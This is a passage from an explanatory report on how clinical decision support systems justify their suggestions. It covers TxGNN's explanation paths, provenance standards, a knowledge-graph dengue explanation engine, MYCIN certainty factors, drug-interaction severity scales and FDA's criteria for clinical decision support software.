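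GraphMask interferes with the predictor's own calculation, so its paths are more likely to reflect how the predictor reached its result than paths from a separate search. Huang and colleagues checked this by deleting links. When they kept only the links that scored above 0.5, about 15% of the graph, accuracy on a standard measure fell only from 0.890 to 0.886. When they kept only the other 85%, it fell to 0.628. This is good evidence that the high-scoring links matter as a group. But there are over a million of them, and the check doesn't establish that the few shown to a user determined a particular prediction.

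A path also doesn't show whether the drug would help or harm. TxGNN's top suggestion for Kleefstra syndrome, a rare disorder that delays speech and development, was the sedative zolpidem. The path runs through a brain receptor that zolpidem acts on. Huang and colleagues note that sedating an underdeveloped brain seems like a bad idea at first, but that anecdotes and some clinical studies describe zolpidem temporarily waking underactive neurons. Because the graph's links have no direction, the same path is consistent with either effect, and the researchers had to consult the medical literature to choose between them.

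In *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, Wang, Huang and colleagues describe how they designed the display. They started with a prototype for COVID-19 drugs and considered several formats, including lists of important entities, paths and whole sections of the graph. After studying how experts in the field reason, they chose paths and grouped them by type so that users could compare one drug's paths with another's. Their method deliberately separates the choice of format from the algorithm that fills it. This is convenient for designers, but it means that a path that faithfully reflects how the system reached its suggestion can look identical on screen to one composed afterwards.

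The user test had 12 participants: five practising physicians, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. Huang and colleagues recruited them through personal contacts, Slack channels and mailing lists. Each person judged 16 predictions, 12 of them correct, and saw some with paths and others with only a confidence score.

| | Confidence score only | With paths |
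|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 54% | 79% |
| Time per prediction | 18 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Participant's own confidence (1–5) | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The gain in accuracy is large but only just statistically significant (P = 0.044). It is also hard to interpret, because 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, so someone who accepted all of them would have scored 75%. The paths may have helped participants recognise good predictions, or they may have made participants more willing to agree with any prediction. Measuring over-reliance would require separate results for the correct and wrong predictions, which the headline results don't give. The extra 40 seconds suggests that participants read the paths, but it would be a long time for a doctor who sees dozens of warnings a day.

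### Recording where a link came from

A doctor who doubts a path may want to know who added a link and on what evidence. This is the link's provenance. An invented record for one link of the warfarin path could look like this:

| Item | Record for "sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9" |
|---|---|
| Source | *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, 2023 |
| Date added | 4 March 2026 |
| Version | 2 (version 1 read "interacts with CYP2C9") |
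| Extraction method | Language model, then checked by a pharmacist |

A triple cannot hold these details. One solution is to give the link its own identifier and store the details in further triples about that identifier, such as (link 4711, has source, *Warfarin and Antibiotics*).

The extraction method matters because software can distort a fact while copying it. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to extract the triples for KPI's graph from descriptions of diseases. A second program merged relations with similar meanings under the most common wording, so "leads to", "results in" and "causes" could all become "causes". Such merging makes the graph tidier but can lose a distinction the source made. Human curators make mistakes too, but if the method is recorded, readers at least know which kind of mistake to look for.

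PROV is a general standard for such records from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Curcin, Fairweather and colleagues (2017), in *Templates as a method for implementing data provenance in decision support systems*, explain its three building blocks. An entity is a piece of data in a fixed state, an activity is something that uses or produces entities, and an agent is a person, organisation or program involved. In PROV, the history of the invented link would read:

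```
link 4711, version 2   was generated by      extraction on 4 March 2026
extraction             used                  Warfarin and Antibiotics, 2023
extraction             was associated with   the pharmacist
```

An entity is fixed, so correcting the link creates a new entity and leaves the old one in place. A hospital investigating a warning from last year can therefore see the link as it was when the warning appeared.

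Curcin and colleagues applied PROV to a diagnostic tool for family doctors that covered 78 conditions. The tool ranked possible diagnoses by how many supporting findings the patient had. Each consultation used several separate programs, so the team created templates, which are provenance records with blanks for each program to fill in. An auditor could then trace a recommendation back to the rules and patient data behind it. These records cover a single consultation and serve much the same purpose as MYCIN's history tree.

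*Semantically enabling clinical decision support recommendations* (Seneviratne, Das and colleagues, 2023) addresses the provenance of the medical knowledge itself. Its vocabulary, G-Prov, extends PROV so that a system can answer a clinician's questions about where a treatment suggestion comes from, which publications support it, and how recent it is.

The team tested its method on an existing set of computer rules for treating type 2 diabetes, which drew on several guidelines but did not record which guideline each rule came from. They extracted recommendations, grades and citations from the American Diabetes Association guideline's chapters on glucose-lowering drugs and heart disease. They then matched the recommendations to the rules by hand, and a medical expert checked the matches. The finished record links a rule to the recommendation it was derived from, along with the grade for the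 quality of the evidence and the sentences and papers behind the recommendation. The clinician's screen shows the source, supporting literature and publication date next to the suggestion.

The date matters because guidelines change. The diabetes guideline changes every year, and the same paper describes a more dramatic change in breast cancer staging. The team extracted 19 staging criteria from the seventh edition of the American cancer staging manual and 407 from the eighth, which added tumour biology to the older measures of size and spread. A patient's stage can therefore change between editions even if the tumour hasn't. The team's software lets a doctor switch between editions, see whether the stage goes up or down, and read why.

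To let software apply guidelines, McCusker, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance models can be extended to support computable clinical guidelines*, represent each piece of advice as a PROV activity that is recommended, optional or discouraged under stated conditions. The software compares these conditions with the patient's current diagnosis and blood pressure to work out what the guideline recommends.

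Recording provenance doesn't guarantee that a source supports the link attached to it. The pharmacist in the invented record could have misread the review, and PROV would store the error. Checking for such errors takes a separate audit of the citations. Many graphs don't record even this much provenance, and Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues list better provenance tracking among the remaining needs of graph-based decision support.

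### The CKG Clinical Explanation Engine

In *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026) combine graph knowledge, rule traces and provenance in one system. An earlier program by Das compares a patient's record with graphs of dengue fever, malaria and influenza and scores each disease. The new system does not change those scores but adds a report of the findings, the reasoning steps, their sources and any recommended actions.

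The engine's main contribution is its treatment of missing data. A dengue test that nobody ordered and a white-cell count that came back normal may both add nothing to the case for dengue, but only the first is a reason to order a test. The engine therefore stores three values for every finding:

- Availability is 1 if the record holds any measurement for the finding and 0 if it holds none.
- Coverage is the share of the finding's expected components that the record contains, from 0 to 1.
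- Activation measures how closely the patient's values match the pattern for the disease, from 0 to 1.

Activation is the square root of (c² + ρ²) ÷ 2, where c measures how evenly the components match and ρ how strongly. If a finding has two components and only one matches, activation is 0.71. It isn't a probability of disease, and neither is coverage. One patient in the paper, number 152, had findings in several states when assessed for dengue:

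| Finding | State | Treatment in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Thickened blood | Measured, activation 1.00 | Evidence that matches dengue |
| Mildly low platelets | Measured, activation about 0.95 | Evidence that matches dengue |
| Low white-cell count | Measured, activation 0 | Stays "measured", not "missing" |
| Some other important findings | Measured, partly represented | Noted as a gap; no test recommended |
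| NS1 and PCR tests for dengue | Not measured | Test possible if the catalogue allows it |

The catalogue in the last row is a fixed list of actions. The engine can recommend a test only if an important finding has not been measured and the catalogue pairs that finding with the test. Das and colleagues call such an action "licensed". The catalogue contains seven pairings for tests and four general actions: oral hydration, rest, review by a clinician and urgent review. If a measured warning sign has an activation of at least 0.50, the engine recommends clinician review and urgent review. Otherwise, if coverage is below 0.80, it recommends hydration, rest and clinician review. The engine does not recommend drugs or doses.

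Each step of the trace has a rule name, the premises, the conclusion and a reason. In plain words, the step that recommends a dengue test looks like this:

```
Rule:        ND-Confirmation
Premises:    important evidence for dengue is unmeasured
             the NS1 test is in the catalogue
Conclusion:  recommend the NS1 test
Reason:      unresolved evidence plus a catalogued action
```

The reason restates the rule without justifying it medically. A doctor would want to know that NS1 testing is useful mainly in the first seven days of symptoms and that an early negative result does not rule out dengue. Das and colleagues mention both facts in their paper, but this step of the trace omits them.

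The trace accurately records how the engine chose its actions, but it is incomplete. Some steps list at most eight findings, and one leaves out a condition that the program tested. The trace also can't explain the diagnosis, because the earlier program assigns diagnoses by sorting patients into two clusters according to four summary numbers. A doctor can therefore see why the engine recommended a test, but not why the earlier program put the patient in the dengue cluster.

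### What the audits of the engine found

Das and colleagues ran the system on six public datasets with 11,289 patients. With three diseases per patient, that gave 33,867 traces. One check found that every trace had a set of facts and a report, but it tested only that these fields were not empty. A stricter check compared 203,202 pairs of numbers between the traces and the original results, and all of them matched.

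Another check compared two labels for whether each finding had been measured. They agreed in 99.29% of 1.7 million rows. The 12,117 disagreements came from five repeated patterns in which one part of the data marked a finding as measured and another marked it as missing, a confusion the engine is meant to prevent. The engine reads the more reliable label, so these errors did not trigger unnecessary tests, but other software that reads the same files could still confuse measured and missing findings. If a record wrongly marks a test as done, the engine could fail to recommend a test the patient needs. The audit could not rule out such errors without going back to the original patient records.

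The most informative experiment used 30 patients, or 90 traces. Das and colleagues compared the normal engine with a version that treated unmeasured, partly represented and non-activating findings all as "missing". The recommended actions changed in 20 of the 90 traces:

| Change when the states were merged | Number |
|---|---|
| Oral hydration added | 10 |
| Rest added | 10 |
| Dengue NS1 test added | 5 |
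| Influenza PCR test added | 5 |
| Urgent review removed | 10 |

The lost urgent reviews all had the same cause. Thickened blood is a warning sign in dengue, and in ten traces the record contained it only in part. When the software counted it as missing, the warning-sign rule no longer applied, so the software gave the default advice to drink and rest. In a milder comparison, the team removed the "partly represented" label but kept the underlying numbers. This changed the wording of all 90 reports without changing any of the actions, so a change in a report's wording may not mean that its advice has changed.

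The experiment shows that the distinction affects the engine's output, but not that the ten patients needed urgent review, because nobody compared the recommendations with the patients' outcomes. The merged version was also deliberately extreme, and a competing product might make only some of its mistakes.

Das and colleagues then tested a trace-checking program by adding five kinds of fault to each of the 90 traces, one at a time: empty premises, a false statement about the patient, an unknown rule, a source file that does not exist, and an action outside the catalogue. The checker caught all 450 faults and accepted all 90 original traces. A program can detect these faults by looking things up. For sources, the checker only confirms that the file exists, so a citation to a real file that contradicts the claim would pass. A medically wrong rule would also pass if the engine had applied it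 correctly.

The engine's current speed would limit where a hospital could use it. Average run times ranged from about 15 to 85 seconds per patient, depending on the dataset, while the CDS Hooks standard is designed for responses in about half a second. Some of the delay may come from reading large spreadsheets, which a hospital version could avoid.

The study did not test clinical validity, including whether the encoded rules and thresholds are medically correct and whether the recommendations are good for patients. The two clinicians on the team reviewed the catalogue of recommendations, but the study had no clinicians use the traces and did not measure whether seeing them changed a decision.

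## What confidence values and severity labels mean

Confidence values that look similar on a screen can mean different things. Das and colleagues' engine gave one patient's platelet count a score of about 0.95, which measures how closely the result fits the pattern for dengue. The .8 that MYCIN attached to Rule 037 measures the strength of the rule. The invented warfarin warning has a confidence of 0.9, with no stated meaning. Words such as "major" and "established" can be just as unclear.

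### Four quantities behind a warning

A number or label on a warning could stand for any of four quantities. The studies that Vega and colleagues summarize show how they differ for warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole:

| Quantity | Question | Warfarin and the antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the conclusion | How likely is the event in a patient like this? | 31% of veterans on both drugs reached an INR of 5 or more |
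| Strength of the rule | How much does this finding change the likelihood? | 2.7 times the odds of a hospital admission for bleeding |
| Quality of the research | How far can we trust the studies? | Observational; nobody assigned the drugs at random |
| Gravity of the harm | How bad would the event be? | A major bleed can be fatal |

An event can still be unlikely when a strong rule predicts it. If 1 in 1,000 similar patients would have been admitted for bleeding anyway, multiplying the odds by 2.7 raises the risk to about 2.7 in 1,000. A doctor who read "Confidence: 0.9" as the chance of a bleed would overestimate it by a factor of several hundred.

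*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that its expert panel considered the likelihood of harm just as important as its severity, but harder to determine without knowing the patient. One panel member argued that severity should also depend on the available alternatives. An interaction would count as more severe when the doctor has an easy alternative, because less risk is then acceptable. On that view, a new antibiotic could raise the severity of an existing interaction even if the interaction's effect on patients stayed the same.

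Some published scales merge the quantities by design. *Level of Significance*, from the supplement reference Natural Medicines, combines severity and likelihood into a rating of major, moderate or minor. An interaction counts as "likely" if well-controlled human studies have demonstrated it, so the term describes the research, not how often patients are harmed. A thoroughly studied interaction that affects one patient in 500 would be rated more likely than a common one that nobody has studied. Natural Medicines' *Stop-light Rating System* also grades the evidence from A (high-quality trials and meta-analyses) to D (anecdotes), so the state of the research affects two of the ratings.

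### The arithmetic of certainty factors

MYCIN's certainty factors run from −1 to 1. A positive factor means the evidence supports the conclusion, and a negative factor means the evidence counts against it. Scott and colleagues define a rule's factor as the strength of belief in the conclusion if the rule's conditions were definitely true.

When two rules bear on the same conclusion, MYCIN combines their factors, X and Y, as follows:

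```
both positive:    X + Y × (1 − X)
both negative:    X + Y × (1 + X)
opposite signs:   (X + Y) ÷ (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|)
```

If two rules support a conclusion with confidence values of 0.6 and 0.5, their combined value is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8, because the second rule closes half of the remaining 0.4 gap to certainty. If a third rule counts against the conclusion with a value of −0.5, the combined value falls to (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

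MYCIN's developers introduced the formula for opposite signs in about 1977 because a single opposing rule could cancel all the supporting ones. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, an account by the developers, the program originally totalled the support and subtracted the opposition. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a conclusion to 0.999, and one opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just under the 0.2 that MYCIN required to treat something as known. The new formula gives about 0.99 in the same case.

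When a rule's conditions are uncertain, MYCIN reduces the rule's support for its conclusions by multiplying the rule's own certainty factor by the certainty of its least certain condition. In the published dialogue, MYCIN assigned a certainty of .8 to the organism being facultative, which is a condition of Rule 037. If the other conditions were certain, the rule would support the Enterobacteriaceae with .8 × .8 = .64, not the .8 printed in its English version, and *Pseudomonas* with .08 instead of .1.

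### Why a certainty factor is not a probability

A certainty factor describes a change in belief. MYCIN's developers originally defined it, for evidence that supports a conclusion, as

CF = (probability after the evidence − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

Adams shows in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that ranking diagnoses by certainty factor can put a less probable diagnosis first. Suppose the evidence raises one diagnosis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%. Dividing each increase by the largest increase possible gives certainty factors of 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5 and 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, so the second diagnosis ranks higher even though it is less probable.

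The developers' partial answer was that the certainty factor is close to the final probability if every candidate starts with a small probability. That is a fair assumption when a program is choosing among many organisms, but MYCIN applied the same arithmetic to yes-or-no questions, where one of the answers must start with a probability of at least 50%.

The original definition also conflicts with the rules for combining factors. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (2013) starts with a 40% probability for a hypothesis, then applies two findings, one with a factor of 0.7 and the other with −0.5. Under the definition, the final probability is 41% if the supporting finding comes first and 76% if it comes second, although the order in which a doctor reads the results should not affect the diagnosis.

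Heckerman removes the conflict by redefining the factor. In one version, a factor of x multiplies the odds of the conclusion by (1 + x) ÷ (1 − x), and combining factors this way usually gives values close to MYCIN's own. A factor of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 9, which raises a conclusion's probability from 10% to 50%, or from 50% to 90%. Even with this definition, a factor of 0.8 can't be converted to a probability without a starting probability, which MYCIN's rules did not include.

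Combining factors in this way also assumes that the findings are independent of one another once we know whether the patient has the disease, which is often untrue in medicine. If one rule uses fever and another uses the white-cell count, and the same inflammation raises both, the system counts much of the same evidence twice. The result also depends on how an author divides up the rules. A single rule of the form "if A or B or C" with a factor of 0.5 gives 0.5 when all three are present, but three separate rules with the same factor give 0.875.

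MYCIN's certainty factors also reflected things other than belief. Its developers gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burn patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the factor partly reflected how serious the infection would be. A factor of 0.2 could mean that the evidence raised the probability by 20%, or that the rule's author was only 20% sure there was any link. The developers also noticed that experts favoured 0.8, and suspected that 0.8 felt less binding than 0.9.

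The recommended therapy depended less on exact certainty factors than one might expect. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases with every factor rounded to a coarser scale. When they allowed only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the list of organisms changed in three cases, but the therapy did not change in any. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the therapy in three. The sample was small, and therapy can stay the same when the list changes because one antibiotic often covers several organisms. Still, the test suggests that small differences between certainty factors meant very little, and that a doctor had no reason to treat 0.8 and 0.7 differently.

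Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, recommend replacing certainty factors with belief networks, which overcome many of these limits. A belief network records which facts depend on which others and attaches probabilities to those dependencies, so its output is a probability, though not necessarily an accurate one.

### Calibration

A confidence value is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Among all the suggestions marked 0.8, about 80% should turn out to be correct. Here is an invented check on 300 suggestions:

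| Confidence shown | Suggestions | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 35 | 35% |

The system is overconfident when it shows 0.9. The 35% in the bottom row is probably close enough to the displayed value, since chance could easily shift a count out of 100 by five. The confidence values are also in the right order, so the developer could correct the display by showing 0.7 instead of 0.9.

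Confidence values can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 165 of 300 suggestions were correct, a program that showed 0.55 for every suggestion would be perfectly calibrated, but the values would not help a doctor decide which suggestions to follow. A program that is well calibrated in one hospital may also be poorly calibrated in another where the disease is more or less common.

Warnings are harder to check than diagnoses. If a system warns that an antibiotic interacts with warfarin, someone has to decide whether "correct" means that the two drugs interact, that this patient's INR rises above 5, or that the patient bleeds. And if the doctor cancels the antibiotic because of the warning, nobody finds out what would have happened if the patient had taken it.

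### GRADE and the quality of research

Many guideline groups judge research with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are prone to bias, contradict each other, don't match the patients or treatments in question, or give imprecise estimates, or if some results seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational studies if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have made it look smaller than it is.

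The evidence that the antibiotic causes bleeding in patients on warfarin would start with a GRADE rating of low. The estimated effect, 2.7 times the odds of bleeding, exceeds the doubling that usually counts as large under GRADE, so reviewers who found no serious flaws might raise the rating to moderate. A rating of low means that better studies could well change the estimate, and neither rating is a probability that the drugs interact.

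In GRADE, reviewers also rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the advice, which they label strong or weak. They can strongly recommend avoiding a drug combination that could cause death if a safe alternative is available, even when the evidence is low-certainty.

### Three severity scales

Drug-interaction warnings usually take their labels from a reference source. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) describes the scales used by the British National Formulary (BNF), the French medicines agency's Thesaurus, and Micromedex, a commercial database widely used in the United States.

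| Level | BNF | Thesaurus | Micromedex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Severe: may threaten life or do permanent damage | Contraindicated | Contraindicated: do not use together |
| 2 | Moderate: may cause considerable distress or partly incapacitate | Not recommended | Major: may threaten life or need treatment to prevent serious harm |
| 3 | Mild: unlikely to trouble most patients | Precautions for use | Moderate: may worsen the condition or require a change of therapy |
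| 4 | Unknown: predicted, but too little evidence to guess the outcome | Take into consideration | Minor: limited effects |

The BNF's labels describe harm, while the French labels are instructions to the doctor. Micromedex uses both kinds, with an instruction as its top label and degrees of harm below it.

Differences between severity scales matter most for serious drug interactions that doctors can manage. ANSM, the French medicines agency, uses "precautions for use", its second-lowest level, when simple measures such as a lower dose or extra monitoring can prevent the interaction, even though the harm prevented may be grave. By contrast, the BNF's severity rating describes what happens if nobody manages the interaction, according to the NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service. A dangerous but easily controlled interaction could therefore be correctly labelled "severe" in Britain and "precautions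 for use" in France.

The second French level, "not recommended", does not imply a milder harm than the first. ANSM's *Thésaurus des interactions médicamenteuses* (2020) gives this label to the combination of the arthritis drug abatacept with live vaccines, and describes the risk as a generalized infection from the vaccine that may be fatal.

The bottom levels are the easiest to misread. "Unknown" in the BNF marks a gap in knowledge, but its place below "mild" makes it look like the smallest harm. "Take into consideration" in the Thesaurus means a risk exists, usually because the drugs' side effects add up, but the agency has no practical measure to propose. If a hospital imported either source and switched off level 4 as trivial, it would discard interactions that nobody has found to be minor.

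The evidence scales conflict more openly:

| Level | BNF | Micromedex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study: formal studies, including studies of drugs that work the same way | Established: controlled studies clearly show the interaction |
| 2 | Anecdotal: one or a few case reports | Theoretical: strong documentation, but no well-controlled studies |
| 3 | Theoretical: predicted from sound theory, laboratory work or similar drugs | Probable: poor documentation, but pharmacology makes it plausible |

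"Theoretical" is the weakest evidence grade in the BNF but the middle one in Micromedex, where it ranks above "probable". A British doctor who moved to an American hospital would probably misread both words. The Thesaurus does not grade evidence.

A severity label also doesn't show how often the harm occurs. The BNF's definition of "severe" is based on what may happen, with no minimum frequency, so a rare or even unconfirmed harm can meet it. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *‘No evidence’ for some warnings of severe outcomes with antibiotics, say researchers* reports on a 2022 study of antibiotic interactions for which the BNF warns of severe outcomes. The researchers found no evidence of substantial risk and called for a stronger evidence base.

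### How often the sources agree

Kontsioti and colleagues compared the complete contents of the three sources, using data from 2018 and 2019. The sources together listed 121,351 interacting drug pairs. Only 6,970 (5.7%) appeared in all three, and 78% appeared in just one.

Part of the gap arises because each source covers different drugs, so Kontsioti and colleagues repeated the comparison for the 690 ingredients that all three covered. The share of pairs listed in all three rose to 15.6%, but more than half still appeared in only one. They suggest that commercial database vendors may include more interactions to protect themselves from lawsuits.

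For severity, they counted as critical the BNF's "severe" and the top two levels of the other scales. Among the 6,970 shared pairs, the proportion rated critical was:

| Source | Rated critical |
|---|---|
| BNF | 43% |
| Thesaurus | 52% |
| Micromedex | 82% |
| All three at once | 25% |

If the sources had assigned critical labels independently at those rates, about 18.5% of the pairs would have been labeled critical by all three. The actual figure, 25%, is not much higher, even though the comparison covers only pairs that every source lists.

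Individual cases show two kinds of disagreement. The BNF rated cytarabine with flucytosine "severe" because one drug reduces the level of the other, while the other two sources put the pair on their lowest level, which looks like a real difference of opinion. Combining anti-inflammatory painkillers with thiazide diuretics can cause kidney failure. The BNF rated this combination "severe", Micromedex "major" and the Thesaurus "precautions for use", but the sources may agree about the danger and differ only in what their scales measure. Labels also change. The Thesaurus had paroxetine with tramadol on its lowest level in 2019, and ANSM raised the pair to "not recommended" in 2020.

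Agreement on evidence was worse. Micromedex graded every interaction, but the BNF graded only 31%. Kontsioti and colleagues measured the overlap between grades with the Jaccard index, which is the number of drug pairs in both groups divided by the number in either. Identical groups score 1. The highest score was 0.047, between the BNF's "study" and Micromedex's "theoretical". Many pairs appear in only one source, which lowers the index however well the sources agree on the pairs they share, but it is still striking that the closest match was between grades with such different names.

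Other comparisons found similar results. According to Kontsioti and colleagues, Fung and colleagues (2017) also found an overlap of about 5% among three commercial databases, excluding minor interactions. Fung and colleagues reported better agreement on severity than earlier studies had, especially for the most severe interactions. Beckett, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined seven references for 159 interactions between medicines and drugs of abuse. Depending on the reference, the severity rating matched the majority's in 31% to 87% of cases, and the advice on what to do matched in 15% to 71%. Some of these percentages are based on fewer than 15 interactions, so the extremes are unreliable.

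Common definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Ken Vosti, an infectious-disease professor at Stanford, told MYCIN's team that even if the Stanford experts settled on the right certainty factors, experts on the East Coast would probably reject them. The panel behind the high-priority criteria also noted that specialists within a single hospital often disagree.

### Adjusting a label to the patient

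A severity label in a reference source applies to a drug pair, not to a particular patient. The panel listed age, other illnesses, other drugs, dose, route and the order in which the patient takes the drugs among the factors that affect how dangerous a pair is. Database vendors know about these factors, but they rate a generic case because the patient's details are in a record system they don't control. Two small exceptions are HL7's warfarin rule, which lowers the grade for diclofenac applied to the skin, and the invented Arden module, which has conditions for age and INR.

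When a source gave different severities for different doses or routes, Kontsioti and colleagues kept the highest. That was reasonable for a comparison, but software that does the same will show the worst-case label even for a patient on the lowest dose.

### Reading a label without its scale

For warfarin with sulfamethoxazole, HelloPharmacist's *Warfarin with Sulfamethoxazole Interaction Details* gives the severity as "major" and the evidence as "established". HelloPharmacist is a consumer website, not an official source. The Irish health service, in HSE's *Trimethoprim and co-trimoxazole drug interactions table* (2023), describes the risk in words, as a possible increase in warfarin's effect with a higher risk of bleeding. (Co-trimoxazole is another name for the combined antibiotic.)

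An interaction can be labeled "established" on the basis of low-certainty evidence. The studies HelloPharmacist describes are observational and concern antibiotics in general, so their evidence would start at low certainty under GRADE. The label "major" doesn't specify a dose. HelloPharmacist suggests considering a warfarin reduction of 10–20% in advance, while UC San Diego Health tells clinicians to expect a reduction of 25–50%, so two doctors could accept the same label and prescribe quite different doses.

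A severity label may not show the direction of the risk. Queensland Health's *Warfarin drug interactions* combines severity and evidence in one label, such as "Major (A)" for quinolone antibiotics and "Moderate (B)" for rifampicin. Quinolones make bleeding more likely, while rifampicin makes it less likely. The table gives the direction in a separate column, so a warning that showed only the label would omit it.

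A doctor who doesn't know the scale can still draw some conclusions. A top-level label is a good reason to check the interaction, because Kontsioti and colleagues found that interactions rated critical in one source were generally more likely to appear in the others. "Moderate" is much less informative, because it is the second of four levels in the BNF and the third of four in Micromedex. An undefined confidence value may help to rank suggestions from the same program, though Adams's example shows that this can fail. It can't be compared with a value from another program.

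The absence of a label is even weaker evidence. According to ANSM's *Thesaurus des interactions médicamenteuses* (2023), a drug may have no entry because no data suggest a problem, because the data on a minor potential risk are too limited, or because good studies found no interaction. An interaction may also be listed under another name. Pharmaceutical Press, which publishes the BNF, warned that the co-trimoxazole entry in one print edition left out the interactions of trimethoprim, so readers had to check both ingredients.

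The vendors could easily solve part of this by displaying what their levels mean. Some have clear definitions, but the expert panel found that clinicians seldom see them. On the warfarin card, replacing "Major" with "Major: may be life-threatening if not managed. Evidence: observational studies" would add one line.

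## What regulators expect the clinician to be shown

US law gives developers a reason to show clinicians the basis for a recommendation. Software that does so and meets three other conditions is not legally a medical device, so developers can sell it without the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review that many devices undergo. The European Union imposes transparency duties directly, but most do not apply yet.

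### The four-part test in US law

Congress created the test in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The agency explains how it interprets the test in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. Software must meet all four criteria:

| Criterion | What the software must do | Example that fails |
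|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid analysing medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment | Software that reads a continuous glucose monitor |
| 2 | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as test results or guidelines | Software that interprets a file of a patient's genetic variants |
| 3 | Support or give recommendations to a health professional | An insulin calculator for patients |
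| 4 | Let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | A ranked list of depression treatments without the full study reports |

Small differences in input can change whether a recommender counts as a device. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings is a pattern. A cancer recommender that reads a patient's raw variant file is therefore a device, while one that uses a single mutation, found with an FDA-authorized test and entered by a doctor, may not be.

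The warfarin warning should meet the first three criteria. FDA's examples include drug-interaction notifications that draw on current drug labeling or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. Whether the warning counts as a device then depends on what the doctor can review.

Software that fails the test can still be sold, but the developer may need FDA clearance first. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can choose other ways to let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation.

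### What FDA recommends showing

The right-hand column applies FDA's recommendations to an invented version of the warfarin software.

| Item | What FDA recommends | Warfarin software |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The purpose, the intended users and the intended patients | For prescribers treating adults |
| Inputs | The data required, how to obtain them, their relevance and the quality needed | Drug orders, prescriptions, INR results and age |
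| Method | A plain-language summary of the general approach | Rules from a panel of pharmacists |
| Data | Enough detail to judge whether the data represent the clinician's own patients | Studies of older people and of veterans |
| Validation | Results of clinical studies, including any groups in which performance is untested or varies widely | A test on past orders at two hospitals |
| Missing values | Inputs that are missing, corrupted or unexpected | No INR result in the past 7 days |
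| Match to the guideline | How the software applied its logic to this patient | Warfarin prescribed 40 days ago; new order for the antibiotic |

The developer can put the first five items in the product's labeling, so a clinician may never see them on screen. The missing values and the patient's own details belong in the software's output. A warfarin card that didn't mention the missing INR would fall short of FDA's advice, even though the CDS Hooks standard allows that omission. FDA also warns against overloading clinicians and recommends showing the information that matters most to the decision first, with more detail available.

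The list includes neither a confidence value nor a severity label, but FDA recommends using data points whose meaning the intended user understands well. An undefined "Confidence: 0.9" would not qualify.

One of FDA's examples is software for end-stage kidney disease. It takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics from the patient's record and lists treatment options from practice guidelines. It meets the fourth criterion because the labeling and the software together do the following:

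- identify the intended users and patients, for a decision that is not urgent
- name the inputs and the data quality needed to extract them from the record
- describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm
- name the guidelines, which themselves describe how they were developed and the studies behind them
- show how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria for each treatment
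- indicate whether any expected data were missing from the record

This resembles a rule trace with provenance attached. The medical justification can stay in the guideline, where the clinician has to look it up.

The guidance uses a cancer tool and a depression tool to show that what a tool displays to clinicians can determine whether it is a device. Both rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for patients like the one being treated. The cancer tool is not a device because it gives clinicians the full study reports, summarizes each study's strength and identifies the closest matches to the patient. The depression tool is a device because it provides neither the full reports nor the closest matches.

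Another FDA example is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Despite the large data set, the software falls short of FDA's expectations because the clinician can't see which inputs it used, whether the validation cases were independent of the training cases, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. FDA does not specify whether a post hoc estimate of the most influential variables would be enough.

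For interaction alerts, FDA advises developers in a footnote to display the source prominently and link directly to a trusted, up-to-date version of it. FDA's example is DailyMed, a US government website of drug labels. The invented warfarin card links to a 2023 review, which is useful background but won't change when the drug's label does.

### Why urgent software fails

In FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, citing a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device even if it fully explains its output.

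In FDA's examples, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin can stay outside device regulation, but software that assesses whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote can't, partly because the decision is urgent.

The criterion depends on how urgent the decision is, not on how busy the clinician is. In its examples of software that passes, FDA assumes that clinicians have "sufficient time and training" to assess the guidelines or studies. This assumption may be unrealistic for routine warnings, given how long participants in the TxGNN user test spent on each prediction with its paths.

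The 29 January correction removed a reference to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion. Urgency now matters mainly under the fourth criterion, although several of FDA's examples still cite both criteria.

### What changed for single recommendations

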